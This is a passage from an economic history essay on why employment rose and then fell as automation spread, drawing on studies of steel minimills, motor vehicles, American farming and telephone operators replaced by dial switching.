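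Bessen reaches a similar division by another method. In his model, productivity growth without enough growth in demand accounts for 361,000, or 80 percent, of the 450,000 production jobs lost between 1950 and 2011. Of the other 89,000, 36,000 reflect only the model's underestimate of employment in 1950. The remaining 53,000 include the combined effects of imported steel, imported goods made of steel, aluminum and the recession of 2007 to 2009. By either method, imports directly account for about a tenth of the lost jobs, or less.

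Imports could have eliminated more jobs than this if they also caused some of the productivity growth. When foreign steel forces the least productive mill to close, average output per worker rises, and an accounting split then attributes those job losses to technology. The economist Gene Grossman raised this objection to earlier studies that found only a minor role for imports.

Collard-Wexler and De Loecker compared productivity growth with the rise in imports across American manufacturing industries from 1972 to 1996. The relationship they found would explain at most a third of steel's productivity growth. If foreign competition also caused a third of the labor saving, imports would account for up to two fifths of the lost jobs. The true share is probably well below that, because import penetration rose less in steel than in most of manufacturing, while productivity rose much more.

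### Minimills

A traditional integrated mill makes iron from ore in a blast furnace and then turns the iron into steel in another furnace. A minimill melts scrap in an electric arc furnace and can be profitable at about a tenth of the size. Early minimills made mostly low-grade products such as reinforcing bars, because arc furnaces couldn't produce steel good enough for sheets until the mid-1980s.

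Collard-Wexler and De Loecker measured the effect of minimills on the industry using confidential census records on individual steel plants from 1963 to 2002. They classified each plant as a minimill or an integrated mill and estimated its total factor productivity, which is output relative to labor, materials and capital combined. They adjusted for the prices each plant charged and paid, because the plants sold different products and used different inputs. They also corrected for biases that arise because productive plants choose different amounts of inputs and unproductive plants close.

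Minimills were about 7.5 percent more productive on average. Good management could have produced that gap, so the study also compared plants owned by the same firm in the same year and found a gap of 8.4 percent. For plants with the same owner in the same state, the gap was 18 percent.

The industry's total factor productivity rose by 22 percent over the period. The shift of production from integrated mills to minimills accounted for 23 percent of that gain, and improvements at the minimills for another 21 percent. Productivity rose by 24 percent at integrated mills, largely because the weak ones shut, and by 10 percent at minimills. Minimills made 24 percent of hot-rolled bar in 1977 and 81 percent in 2002, and integrated mills that specialized in bars were much less likely to survive than those that specialized in sheets.

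A 22 percent gain in total factor productivity could accompany the loss of four fifths of the workforce because labor was only about a fifth of cost. That share is implied by minimills' wages, which were about 6 percent lower than those at integrated mills and, as Collard-Wexler and De Loecker calculate, lowered minimills' costs by only 1.2 percent. With labor at a fifth of cost, if output per worker quadruples and nothing else changes, total factor productivity rises by only about a third.

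Labor's small share of cost is a second possible reason for the job losses, besides satiation. When labor is a fifth of cost, saving labor lowers the price so little that the elasticity of demand would have to exceed 5 for jobs to grow, and even Bessen's estimate for 1860 is lower than that.

Steel prices fell further than savings on labor alone would have allowed. The real price halved between 1982 and 2000, partly because competition reduced mills' markups. Tonnage rose by only about 30 percent between 1982 and 2002. Even if the price cuts caused all of that increase, the price elasticity of demand was below 0.4.

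A separate estimate for hot-rolled sheet steel also suggests that demand is inelastic. The Indiana Business Research Center's *Analyzing the Price of Hot-Rolled Sheet Steel* estimates that a 1 percent price rise by American producers cuts their sales by 0.69 percent, while a 1 percent rise in the import price increases their sales by 0.41 percent. If both prices rise by 1 percent, American producers lose only 0.28 percent of their sales, because much of the response to price comes from buyers switching between domestic and foreign steel.

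Collard-Wexler and De Loecker attribute the fall in employment mainly to minimills, although their calculations break down the sources of productivity growth, not of job losses. In their data, the dollar value of shipments per worker was 23 percent higher at integrated mills than at minimills in 1963, and by 2002 there was no significant difference. Minimills therefore did not reduce employment simply by needing fewer workers for the same sales. They also forced the less efficient integrated mills to close, and the surviving mills of both kinds came to make steel with far fewer workers. By 2025 only two companies still ran integrated mills in the United States, while 47 ran minimills, according to the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS, 2026).

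### The assembly line and the mass market

Henry Ford introduced the moving assembly line in 1913. The line carried each car past workers who stayed in place and each repeated one small job, so nobody lost time walking between cars or fetching parts. It changed how work was organized more than it changed the machinery, and every additional car still took many hours of labor.

Bessen estimates that the elasticity of demand for motor vehicles fell from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. His coefficients imply that output per hour grew about elevenfold between those years, but his average growth rate of 1.4 percent a year would give less than a fourfold increase. A roughly threefold jump between 1910 and 1920 would account for most of the gap. Bessen reports that productivity was far lower in 1910 than in 1920 and credits Ford with the difference.

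A mass market for cars could open quickly because, in Bessen's estimates, people differ less in how they value a car than in how they value uses of cloth. If most buyers would pay similar amounts, a falling price soon becomes low enough for nearly all of them to buy. In his fitted curves, sales rise from 16 to 84 percent of their ceiling when the price relative to wages falls by a factor of about 13 in cotton, 5 in steel and less than 3 in motor vehicles. That is why employment grew faster in car factories than in cotton mills even though productivity grew more slowly.

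Horse-drawn vehicles disappeared just as quickly. American output of carriages, buggies and sulkies fell from 538,000 in 1914 to 34,000 in 1921, and output of farm wagons and horse-drawn business vehicles from 534,000 to 67,000. Part of the growth in car sales therefore came from buyers switching from horse-drawn vehicles, much as steel rails had replaced iron ones, and some of the new factory jobs replaced jobs in carriage shops.

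The elasticity estimate of 6.77 is unreliable. Bessen's employment data include only two years before 1929 (1910 and 1920), and he took the 1910 production figure from Wikipedia. His fitting method also gives very little weight to years with low sales. The fitted curve implies that Americans bought only about 7,000 vehicles in 1910, a small fraction of the actual number. He also fits a simpler curve, a quadratic in logarithms, whose coefficients imply an elasticity of about 2.6 for that year. Demand was probably elastic, as both estimates suggest, but how elastic is unknown.

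It is also unclear how much of the saving reached buyers of motor vehicles. Bessen could compare productivity with prices for cotton and steel, but he had no suitable price series for motor vehicles because the official index adjusts for quality improvements, unlike his count of vehicles.

### Why vehicle employment peaked so late

By Bessen's account, motor vehicle employment peaked nearly a century after textile employment. Most of that delay came from a later start. The power loom reached American mills in 1814, and the assembly line began 99 years later, in 1913.

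Bessen uses these dates against a rival theory in which people satisfy one want after another as their incomes grow, buying cloth first and cars much later. He argues that each boom followed an invention, not the saturation of an earlier market. The dates support him but don't rule out a role for income, since few people in 1814 could have afforded even a cheap car.

Slow productivity growth also postponed the peak. Bessen estimates that demand for vehicles becomes inelastic when annual sales reach about 45 per thousand people, which probably happened around 1960. If the elasticity then fell to 0.5, productivity growth of 1.4 percent a year would cut the industry's employment by 0.7 percent a year, and population growth of 1 percent would more than offset that loss. At cotton's productivity growth of 2.9 percent, the annual loss would be about 1.5 percent and employment would already be falling.

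### Repeat purchases, quality and income

People still buy cars in a saturated market because cars wear out. Bessen's curve levels off at about 65 vehicles a year per thousand people. If a vehicle lasts twelve years, those sales keep roughly 775 on the road for every thousand people. Nearly all of these sales replace old vehicles, and a price cut barely changes how many are needed.

First-time purchases depend on ownership continuing to spread. In a hypothetical town of a thousand people, 300 own cars, each car lasts ten years and 40 more people buy their first car every year. Dealers sell 30 replacements and 40 first cars a year, or 70 in all. Once ownership levels off at 600, they sell only 60 replacements a year. Sales have fallen even though twice as many people own cars and the price has not changed. An industry that makes durable goods can therefore pass its peak just because ownership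 has stopped growing. Longer-lasting cars would reduce sales further.

Bessen counts a car from 1910 and a car from 2007 as one vehicle each, so his figures leave out improvements in quality and understate growth in both demand and productivity. This does not bias his employment predictions, because the same count appears in both measures. But buyers who want no more cars may still pay for safer and more comfortable ones. If those take more labor to build, the extra work supports employment without increasing the number of vehicles sold.

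Income is the hardest influence to separate from price. Between 1860 and 2011, real GDP per person rose seventeenfold while output per hour in steel rose more than a hundredfold, and Bessen concludes that falling prices mattered more than rising incomes. The comparison is less convincing for cars, where productivity grew much more slowly. When Bessen lets income and price affect demand for motor vehicles differently, the best estimate makes demand 1.8 times as sensitive to income as to price. The margin of error is wide enough that the two effects could be equal, so we cannot tell from his data whether falling prices or rising incomes did more to raise demand for cars.

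## Agriculture

Farming's share of American workers fell throughout the nineteenth century and kept falling in the twentieth. But the number of farm workers rose until 1910 and then began to fall. The share alone therefore doesn't show the ninety years in which farms added workers.

The shares in the table come from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) report *Farm Labor, Use of Fertilizer, Farm Expenditures, and Cash Rent*. The other columns use USDA estimates of farm employment and of the number of people each farm worker supplied.

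| Year | Farming's share of the labor force | Farm workers | US population | Farm workers per 1,000 people | Share of people supplied who lived abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 71.8% | 2.4 million | 9.6 million | 250 | 7% |
| 1840 | 68.6% | 4.4 million | 17.1 million | 257 | 6% |
| 1860 | 58.9% | 7.3 million | 31.5 million | 232 | 10% |
| 1880 | 49.4% | 10.1 million | 50.3 million | 201 | 20% |
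| 1900 | 37.5% | 12.8 million | 76.1 million | 168 | 25% |
| 1910 | 31.0% | 13.6 million | 92.4 million | 147 | 14% |
| 1920 | 27.0% | 13.4 million | 106.5 million | 126 | 17% |
| 1940 | 17.1% | 11.0 million | 132.1 million | 83 | 3% |
| 1959 | 6.0% | 7.4 million | 177.1 million | 42 | 11% |

Other series also peak in 1910 but at a lower level. The population census counted 11.6 million farm workers that year, and Lebergott's *Labor Force and Employment, 1800–1960* (1966) puts the number at 11.8 million, hardly more than in 1900. The totals depend on who counts as a farm worker and when the count is done. Most farm workers were farmers and their unpaid relatives, and many worked only part of the year. In 1959 the number at work ranged from 4.7 million in January to 7.2 million in June.

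### How strongly people respond to cheaper food

The number of farm workers per thousand inhabitants stayed near 250 until 1850 and then fell to 147 by 1910. If cheaper food had led people to buy so much more of it that farms needed more workers, this number would have risen, as the number of cotton mill workers did in the 1820s. Growing incomes and exports should also have pushed it up, so demand must have responded only weakly to price.

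The usual explanation begins with Engel's law, named after the German statistician Ernst Engel, who found in the 1850s that richer households spend a smaller share of their income on food. Suppose a family earns $1,000 and spends $500 of it on food. If its income doubles and its food spending rises to $700, food's share of its income falls from 50 to 35 percent. The income elasticity of food spending in this example is about 0.5, and Engel's law means that this elasticity is below 1.

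People can eat only so much, which also limits how much more food they buy when prices fall. Like steelmakers, farmers sell a material that accounts for only part of what the final buyer pays. Olmstead and Rhode report in *Farms and Farm Structure* that farmers received about half of what consumers spent on food in 1913 and later only about a fifth.

Parker and Klein (1966), in *Productivity Growth in Grain Production in the United States, 1840–60 and 1900–10*, compared the labor used to produce a bushel of grain in 1839 and around 1909. Labor per bushel of wheat fell from 3.17 hours to 0.76, so output per hour roughly quadrupled. For oats and corn, output per hour rose about 3.6-fold. Bessen converts these gains into annual growth of 2.4 percent for corn, 2.3 percent for oats and 2.6 percent for wheat. His rates fit a span of about 55 years, between the midpoints of the two periods in the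 title. Over the 70 years between the two harvests, the rates are 1.9, 1.9 and 2.1 percent. Both sets are approximate, because much of the early labor data comes from prize-winning farms and from plantations.

Parker and Klein's acreages and yields imply that output of each grain grew about sevenfold while the population grew 5.4-fold. Output per person therefore rose by about 23 percent for corn, 38 percent for wheat and 42 percent for oats. It would have had to rise roughly fourfold, as output per worker did, to keep the same share of the population working on grain. In logarithms, output per person grew about a fifth as much as output per worker.

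In the formula f × s × ε − 1, the product f × s × ε was therefore at most about 0.2. If labor made up half the cost of grain and buyers received the whole saving, the price elasticity was about 0.4. Even that is probably too high, because it attributes to lower prices growth that came from exports and rising incomes. If all the growth were instead attributed to income per person, which at least doubled over those seventy years, the income elasticity would be no more than about 0.5. These figures are for grain, much of which went to livestock, and not for food as a whole.

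The same calculation gives a similar result for the twentieth century. Gardner (2006), in *American Agriculture in the Twentieth Century*, reports that the United States came to produce seven times the farm output of 1900 with a third of the labor, so output per worker grew about 21-fold. The population grew 3.7-fold, so output per person nearly doubled. Measured in logarithms, growth in output per person was again about a fifth of growth in output per worker. Demand seems to have responded as weakly when farm employment was rising as when it was falling. These figures show no sign of the drop in elasticity that Bessen estimates for cotton, steel and cars.

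### What raised farm employment

Population growth was the main cause of the rise in farm employment. Between 1820 and 1910, the number of Americans grew 9.6-fold while the number of farm workers grew 5.7-fold, so farms needed fewer workers per inhabitant.

Exports mattered most between 1860 and 1880. Lebergott attributes the growth of farm employment in those decades to American wheat winning markets from growers in England, India and Ukraine. Based on USDA's figures, he seems to overstate the case. The number of people abroad whom American farms supplied rose from about 3.4 million to 11 million, but that rise was only a third of the total increase in people supplied. Exports accounted for about 15 percent of the total increase in the twenty years before 1860 and about 7 percent between 1880 and 1910.

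Exports are also the strongest evidence for the elasticity account in farming. A foreign miller could switch from Ukrainian to American wheat over a small difference in price, so foreign demand for American wheat was much more elastic than demand for bread. But American farmers could gain sales this way only while there were rivals left to displace.

New land let farmers feed a growing population without adding more labor to the same fields. Land in farms more than tripled between 1850 and 1910, according to Olmstead and Rhode. The region north and west of the Ohio River grew 32 percent of the country's wheat in 1839 and about 87 percent around 1909. If farmers had stayed in the East, they would presumably have needed more labor per bushel, though Parker and Klein lacked the data to estimate how much more.

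Farm employment peaked when the number of farm workers per inhabitant began to fall faster than the population grew. Between 1820 and 1910, the population grew by 2.5 percent a year, while the number of farm workers per inhabitant fell by 0.6 percent a year. Between 1910 and 1959, population growth slowed to 1.3 percent a year, while the number of farm workers per inhabitant fell by 2.6 percent a year.

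As with motor vehicles, the speed of automation therefore helped determine when employment peaked. If f × s × ε is 0.2 and the population grows by 2.5 percent a year, farm employment rises if productivity grows by less than about 3.1 percent a year. With population growth of 1.3 percent, the limit drops to about 1.6 percent.

Agricultural employment followed an inverted U without elastic demand. The elasticity account explains well why farm work per inhabitant shrank as productivity rose, since demand was inelastic, but it does not explain the ninety years of growth in farm employment.

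### Mechanization task by task

Nineteenth-century machines saved labor mainly on grain. The reaper, which farmers began to use in significant numbers in the 1850s, cut the standing crop, and the thresher separated the grain from the chaff. An acre of wheat took 13.9 hours to harvest in 1839 and 2.4 hours around 1909. Parker and Klein find that harvesting and threshing machines produced over 80 percent of the gain from mechanization in wheat and oats. No one had yet built a satisfactory corn harvester, so nearly all the savings in corn came from replacing the hoe with horse-drawn cultivators.

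Parker and Klein also separated the effect of the machines from that of the move west. With the machines of 1909 but the farm regions of 1839, output per hour in wheat would have been 2.5 times as high as in 1839. With the move west alone, it would have been 1.1 times as high, and with both, 3.8 times. The combined gain was larger than the two separate gains would suggest because improved plows and planters saved more labor in the West than elsewhere.

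Their figures imply that total hours of work on the three grains roughly doubled over the seventy years, while farm employment tripled. Most of the added workers therefore probably did other work that was still done by hand, such as picking cotton and milking cows.

The combine, which merges a reaper and a thresher, went on sale in the 1880s, but early models were so large that only big western ranches could use them. American farms had 4,000 combines in 1920 and 190,000 in 1940. By 1950 combines harvested almost 95 percent of the country's wheat acreage.

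Tractors spread faster, from about 1,000 in 1910 to 920,000 in 1930 and more than 4 million in 1953. The first ones could plow but not work among growing plants. A general-purpose model of 1924 could do both. Tractors also saved farmers the time spent looking after horses and mules, whose number fell from 26.5 million in 1915 to 3.1 million in 1960. According to Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001), draft animals had eaten the output of about 22 percent of harvested cropland. Farmers could now use that land to grow food for people, so the tractor increased the food supply as well as saving labor.

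Farmers mechanized cotton picking and milking last. John Rust built a working cotton picker in 1928, but the country had only 107 of the machines in 1945. It had 38,000 by 1961, and by 1970 they harvested virtually the whole crop. Tractors took over much of the plowing in the South in the 1930s, but landowners still needed pickers every fall. Once machines could also pick the cotton, landowners had little reason to keep the workers. Milking machines dated from 1905, but farmers still milked perhaps 90 percent of cows by hand just before the Second World War, partly because many farms had no electricity. By the mid-1960s, machines milked nearly every cow in commercial herds.

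From the 1930s on, hybrid corn and cheap fertilizer also saved labor by raising yields, because plowing an acre takes about the same time whether it yields 30 bushels or 60.

Some farm work also moved to other industries. Farmers who had raised and fed their own horses, for example, now bought tractors and fuel. By 1959 more than 6 million people developed, made or sold farm supplies or provided related services. USDA judged that jobs in farm equipment and supplies had grown by almost as much as farm jobs had fallen. If that is right, farm employment fell by more than the total labor needed to feed the country.

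### Push and pull

People can leave farming because farms need fewer of them ("labor push") or because other work pays better ("labor pull"). Both lower farming's share of employment and raise wages, so economists can't use employment and wage data to tell them apart.

Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke (2009), in *Structural Change out of Agriculture*, use prices instead. Faster productivity growth on farms makes food cheaper relative to manufactured goods, and faster growth in factories does the opposite. In their model, households get utility from food (c_A) and manufactures (c_M) according to

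U = α ln(c_A − γ) + ln(c_M + μ)

Here α is the weight of food in preferences, γ is the food a household needs to subsist, and μ is what it can provide for itself, such as laundry done by hand. Because households need γ whatever their income, demand for food grows more slowly than income, and better farming frees workers for other jobs (the push). Because they already have μ, demand for manufactures grows faster than income, and better factories draw workers in (the pull). Each effect disappears if its parameter is zero.

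In the United States, the price of manufactured goods relative to farm goods fell steadily until 1918, fluctuated until the end of the Second World War and then rose. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke conclude that workers left farming mainly because rising productivity in industry pulled them away before the First World War, and mainly because rising farm productivity pushed them out after the Second. Separate productivity estimates agree. Productivity grew about 1 percentage point a year faster outside farming than in it from 1820 to 1948, but from 1948 to 2002 it grew by 1.7 percent a year on farms and 1.4 percent elsewhere. The price series also fits poorly with the elasticity account, in which falling prices raise demand enough to increase employment, because food was becoming more expensive relative to manufactured goods in the decades when farm employment grew.

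They then regressed the growth rate of farming's employment share on the relative price of manufactures in 13 countries. When that price was 10 percent lower, the share's annual rate of decline was about 0.4 percentage points higher, which suggests that pull had the stronger effect. In the published version, *Structural Change Out of Agriculture* (2011), which covers 12 countries, pull dominates until 1920 and push after 1960.

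The method detects pull more reliably than push. If productivity grows equally fast in both sectors, the relative price of manufactures still rises in the model, so only a strong rise is good evidence of push. The model also leaves out foreign trade. With trade, better farming can draw workers into agriculture, because a country can export what its own people don't eat. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke defend the omission because the United States exported less than 10 percent of its grain in the late nineteenth century. But USDA's broader measure, which covers all farm products, shows that a quarter of the people supplied by American farms in 1900 lived abroad, so the omission is harder to defend for that period. Because they study farming's share of employment, "pull" before 1910 means that other industries hired faster than farms did, while the number of farm workers was still rising.

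Studies of a single machine can measure more directly how much mechanization pushed workers out of farming, but studies of the cotton picker disagree. Peterson and Kislev (1986), in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, jointly modeled the supply of and demand for hand pickers. They attributed 79 percent of the fall in hand picking to higher wages outside farming and 21 percent to cheaper machine harvesting. *Better Opportunities or Worse?* (2005), which uses newly reconstructed data for 12 cotton states from 1949 to 1964, concludes instead that lower demand for farm labor mattered more than the wages workers could earn elsewhere.

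The two results are less contradictory than they seem. The later study counts government farm programs and falling cotton prices, as well as machines, among the causes of lower demand for labor, so it doesn't show that machines alone outweighed wages. Wages also affect mechanization. When factory wages rise, pickers leave, the remaining pickers cost more, and some landowners buy machines they would not otherwise have bought. Whether the resulting job losses are attributed to machines or to wages is partly a matter of definition.

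The evidence that machines pushed workers off farms is stronger for tractors. *Have Robots Taken All of Our Jobs Before?* (2019) uses the mix of crops in each area to predict where farmers would adopt tractors, since tractors suited some crops better than others. This helps separate the effect of tractors from the effect of local wages, which might also have led farmers to mechanize. For every farm resident in 1910 whom tractors could affect, 0.4 residents had left the farm by 1930 and 0.5 by 1940.

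### How long the adjustment took

Over the same period, local manufacturing gained 0.2 jobs for each of those residents. That might have been enough for many of the families, because farm residents include children and others who would not have taken a factory job. But many people still moved away, found other work or had none.

In the three decades after the peak, from 1910 to 1940, the number of people living on farms stayed between 30.5 and 32.5 million, according to Olmstead and Rhode. It fell in the Northeast and Midwest but grew in the South and West until 1935. The Depression reversed the flow away from farms between 1931 and 1933, when about 750,000 more people moved to farms than left them. Lebergott describes part of the later fall in farm employment as a cut in "disguised unemployment", meaning that many people whose work wasn't needed had stayed on farms because they had nowhere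 better to go.

More than 15 million people left farms between 1945 and 1960, when other jobs were plentiful, leaving about 16 million. Sharecroppers, who worked a landowner's fields for part of the crop, were among the hardest hit. Their number in the South fell from 776,000 in 1930 to 121,000 in 1959. Black farmers fared worst. Nonwhite tenants, most of them Black, ran 718,000 farms in 1920 but only 86,000 in 1959.

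Much of the adjustment took place between generations. Olmstead and Rhode stress that off-farm jobs especially attracted farmers' children. Consistent with this, the share of farm operators under 35 fell from about 29 percent in 1910 to 8 percent in 1997. Other families kept the farm and earned their living elsewhere. In 1988, farms with sales below $10,000 made up 47 percent of all farms and lost money as a group, so their owners depended on other income. Gardner finds that the farm households remaining in 2000 were richer than ever, both in absolute terms and relative to other households, but this finding does not cover the families who had left.

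The decline in farm employment lasted roughly a century. *Farm Labor* reports that between 1950 and 2000 the number of farmers and family workers fell from 7.6 million to 2.1 million, and the number of hired workers fell from 2.3 million to 1.1 million. Hired employment then leveled off. Wage and salary jobs in agriculture rose from 1.07 million in 2010 to 1.18 million in 2024, with the largest gain at firms that provide services to crop farmers, according to WLJ's *Employment in US ag grew 10% from 2010-24* (2025).

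## Telephone operators

Telephone operators, like hand weavers, were one occupation within a larger industry, and machines eventually took over nearly all of their work. The number of operators in the United States still grew for about fifty years, even though telephone companies were replacing them with automatic equipment for the last thirty.

### The switchboard

Until the late 1910s, operators connected almost every American telephone call by hand. When a caller lifted the handset, a lamp lit up on a switchboard at the local exchange. The operator asked whom the caller wanted and completed the circuit by plugging a wire into the right socket.

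An exchange served up to 10,000 subscribers, so many calls within a big city had to pass between exchanges. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes how AT&T, whose regional Bell companies provided most of the country's telephone service, divided the work of connecting these calls among operators. An "A" operator took the request, a "B" operator rang the person called, and sometimes a third operator linked the exchanges. At busy times, an A operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour and a B operator 800 to 1,000.

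A network with N subscribers has N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, which is more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers. Operators connected only the calls people made, but as a city's network grew, more calls passed through two or three operators, and each operator had to learn more exchange names and switchboard positions.

Feigenbaum and Gross model the cost of manual switching as proportional to the number of possible connections, so doubling the number of subscribers quadruples the cost. This overstates how fast costs grew in the country as a whole. Between 1902 and 1917, when nearly all switching was manual, the number of telephones grew fivefold and the number of calls fourfold, but telephone companies' workforce grew only 3.3-fold. National totals combine thousands of separate local networks, though, so costs per call could still have been rising in the largest cities.

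### What the dial automated

Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. In the system later built on it, each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved a series of selectors to connect the two lines. This split the operator's work between the caller and the machine.

Dial switching fully automated local calls but only partly automated the operator's occupation. Operators still connected long-distance calls, looked up numbers, dealt with emergencies and served subscribers who had no dial. AT&T's engineers expected dial to reduce the number of operators needed in large cities by up to 80 percent.

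The work left for operators after automation was harder, and companies gave it to experienced women. Young white American-born women made up 72 percent of the telephone industry's operators in 1910 and 28 percent in 1940.

### How many operators there were

No one has counted operators on the same basis from 1900 to the present, so the table combines census records from Feigenbaum and Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024) with totals from Price's *Goodbye, Operator* (2019). The 1970 figure comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *US Census Bureau Daily Feature for September 1* (2010), and two later figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and its May 2011 edition.

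| Year | Telephone industry | All employers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1902 | about 40,000 | | estimate from company payrolls |
| 1910 | 73,000 | 75,000 | Feigenbaum and Gross |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 140,000 | Feigenbaum and Gross |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 205,000 | Feigenbaum and Gross |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 194,000 | Feigenbaum and Gross |
| about 1950 | 342,000 | | Price |
| 1960 | under 250,000 | | Price |
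| 1970 | | 420,000 | U.S. Census Bureau |
| 1984 | 40,000 | | Price |
| 2002 | | 46,000 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2011 | | 15,000 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2019 | 1,460 | | Price |

The estimate for 1902 assumes that a little over half of the companies' 78,752 employees were operators, as in 1910.

Price gives 178,000 operators for 1920, about 40,000 more than Feigenbaum and Gross find. Feigenbaum and Gross leave out farm residents and anyone under 16, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Company payrolls support the higher number. Interpolating between the 1917 and 1922 surveys gives about 290,000 telephone company employees in 1920. According to the census, 65 percent of telephone workers were operators, which implies about 190,000 operators. The same calculation for 1930 gives about 194,000, much closer to the census count. The census records therefore probably miss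 many operators in 1920 and overstate the growth over the following decade.

ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an entry in an engineering history wiki, puts the peak number of operators at more than 350,000 in the late 1940s, all of them at AT&T. It gives no source, but Price's figure of 342,000 is close, so a peak of around 350,000 at the telephone companies is believable. The economics blog Conversable Economist claims that another million or so operators ran private switchboards in offices, hotels and factories in 1950. That is almost certainly wrong, because Feigenbaum and Gross count only 41,000 operators outside the telephone industry in 1940.

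The date of the peak is uncertain because the 1970 figure presumably includes operators at private switchboards, whom the totals for 1950 and 1960 seem to leave out. The occupation as a whole may therefore have peaked around 1970, about twenty years after the number of operators employed by telephone companies did.

The figure for 1984 looks too low to be a full count, since the household survey behind FRED's *Employed full time* found 66,000 women working full time as telephone operators in 2000. The figures for 2002 and 2011 leave out private switchboard operators, whom BLS counts as a separate occupation. There were still 34,280 switchboard operators in May 2025, according to WageDex, which republishes BLS data. *Telephone Operators*, a careers-site listing, projects that telephone operator jobs will fall 28 percent between 2024 and 2034, to 2,900, which implies about 4,000 in 2024.

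### Why this was not elastic demand

Telephone operator employment followed a rough inverted U, with a dip in the 1930s. But the elasticity explanation requires automation to lower prices, and dial service did not lower them.

When a Bell company converted a city to dial, it usually raised its rates. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) find that AT&T did not pass on its savings and instead cited the cost of the new equipment when it asked regulators for higher prices. Pass-through (f) was therefore zero or negative. When f is zero, f × s × ε − 1 equals −1 whatever the elasticity (ε), so each one percent saving in labor removed one percent of the jobs. Dial service also wasn't much better for customers, since it saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone.

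However, manual switching was getting more expensive in big cities, and AT&T automated largely to slow the growth of its costs. Without automation, rates might have risen even more, but no one has measured by how much.

Operator jobs grew because the telephone network grew. Americans had 2.4 million telephones in 1902 and 19.5 million in 1937. Calls per telephone fell by about a fifth, so all the growth in calls came from additional telephones. This was mostly a shift in demand, as population and incomes grew and every new subscriber made a telephone more useful to everyone else. Competition may have helped by lowering prices after the original Bell patents expired in 1894 and thousands of independent companies entered the business, but few of those companies used automatic switches.

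Growth in calls made up for the operators' jobs lost to dial telephones until the Depression slowed it. Between 1917 and 1927, the number of calls rose by 45 percent and the number of women the telephone companies employed, most of them operators, rose by 42 percent. Over the next ten years, calls rose by only 6 percent and the number of women fell by 16 percent. The share of Bell telephones with dials rose from 32 percent in 1930 to 60 percent in 1940. During the Second World War, the government restricted the use of copper and conversions to dial practically stopped, which probably helps explain why the number of operators then rose so far above its 1930 level.

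### Young women in cities that converted

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) compare cities to find out what happened to the people whose jobs disappeared. National totals can't show this, because the network was adding operators in some places while dial removed them in others. The study covers 2,846 cities with at most 100,000 inhabitants in 1920, of which 261 had converted to dial by 1940. Companies usually converted a city of this size all at once, in a few minutes. Feigenbaum and Gross dated the conversions by using an AT&T list and reading more than 26,000 newspaper pages.

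They then used the full censuses of 1910 to 1940 to compare each city before and after its conversion with cities that had not converted. For women of age j in city i and census year t, they estimate

Y = β × Post + (city and age) + (age and year) + (population controls)

Y is an outcome such as the share of women with jobs, and Post is 1 if the city has converted and 0 otherwise. The terms in brackets remove lasting differences between cities, nationwide changes over time and differing trends in large and small cities, so β is the remaining change that followed conversion. They also run an event study, which replaces Post with the number of years before or after conversion to show whether the cities were already diverging before they converted.

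The comparison is credible because similar cities converted at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not get it until March 1939. Young women's employment rates had also followed similar trends in both groups of cities before conversion.

After a city converted, the number of young white American-born women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent and did not recover. These jobs had made up about 2 percent of the group's employment. Because as many as 40 percent of operators left each year, 10 to 15 percent of women in the most affected cohorts might have filled the lost openings.

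Yet the share of young women with jobs did not fall. It rose by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, while the share working as operators fell by 0.66 points. The standard error of the employment estimate is 0.43 points, so an employment loss as large as the loss of operator jobs is unlikely, though it can't be ruled out at the usual 5 percent level.

Among young women who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in typing and secretarial work by 0.5. Women aged 21 to 25 moved mostly into secretarial work, which paid about as much as operator work, and teenagers mostly into restaurant jobs, which paid less. Most of the additional secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers found new uses for women whom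 the telephone company would otherwise have hired.

The census did not record wages until 1940, which limits the evidence on whether these women had to accept worse pay. The study finds no clear fall in their pay, but its estimates can't exclude a 10 percent rise or fall.

The adjustment was smooth partly because office work was expanding quickly and dial eliminated only one in fifty of young women's jobs. In the cities that the Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after the switch to dial.

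### The operators who lost their jobs

Women who were already operators did worse than those who came after them. Most women changed their names when they married, which made them hard to follow from one census to the next, so Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people link their ancestors to census records. They traced 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and another 11,220 from 1930 to 1940, or about one in six of the operators in the cities they studied. Women whose descendants research family history may not be typical, so the study gives more weight to the kinds of women the website tends to miss.

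The paper compares the operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhoods, in cities that converted and cities that didn't. Ten years later, operators in converted cities were 8 percentage points less likely to still be telephone company operators, a drop of about a third in the share who stayed in the job. Few had moved to other jobs in the telephone industry or to private switchboards.

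Operators over 25 from converted cities were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all, while the effect on younger women's employment was smaller and less certain. Former operators from these cities who still had jobs were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved into a lower-paying occupation.

A 1933 government survey, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, asked 78 displaced operators what they were doing a year later. The telephone company had rehired 18 and other employers had hired 33, leaving 27 in neither group. Many of those who found work had been unemployed first and then earned less than before.

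AT&T told the unions that normal turnover and retirement accounted for most of the lost jobs, according to ETHW. With turnover as high as 40 percent a year, that is a plausible explanation for the total, but it leaves out the women who had made a career of operating switchboards. In English bootmaking, the old trade had shrunk mainly because young men stopped entering it, but a dial conversion eliminated most of a city's operator jobs overnight, so established operators had much less time to adjust.

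### Why AT&T took until 1978

AT&T's companies installed their first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919, thirty years after Strowger's invention. They converted their last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in June 1978. In their companion study, Feigenbaum and Gross offer different explanations for why the companies started so late and why they took so long to finish.

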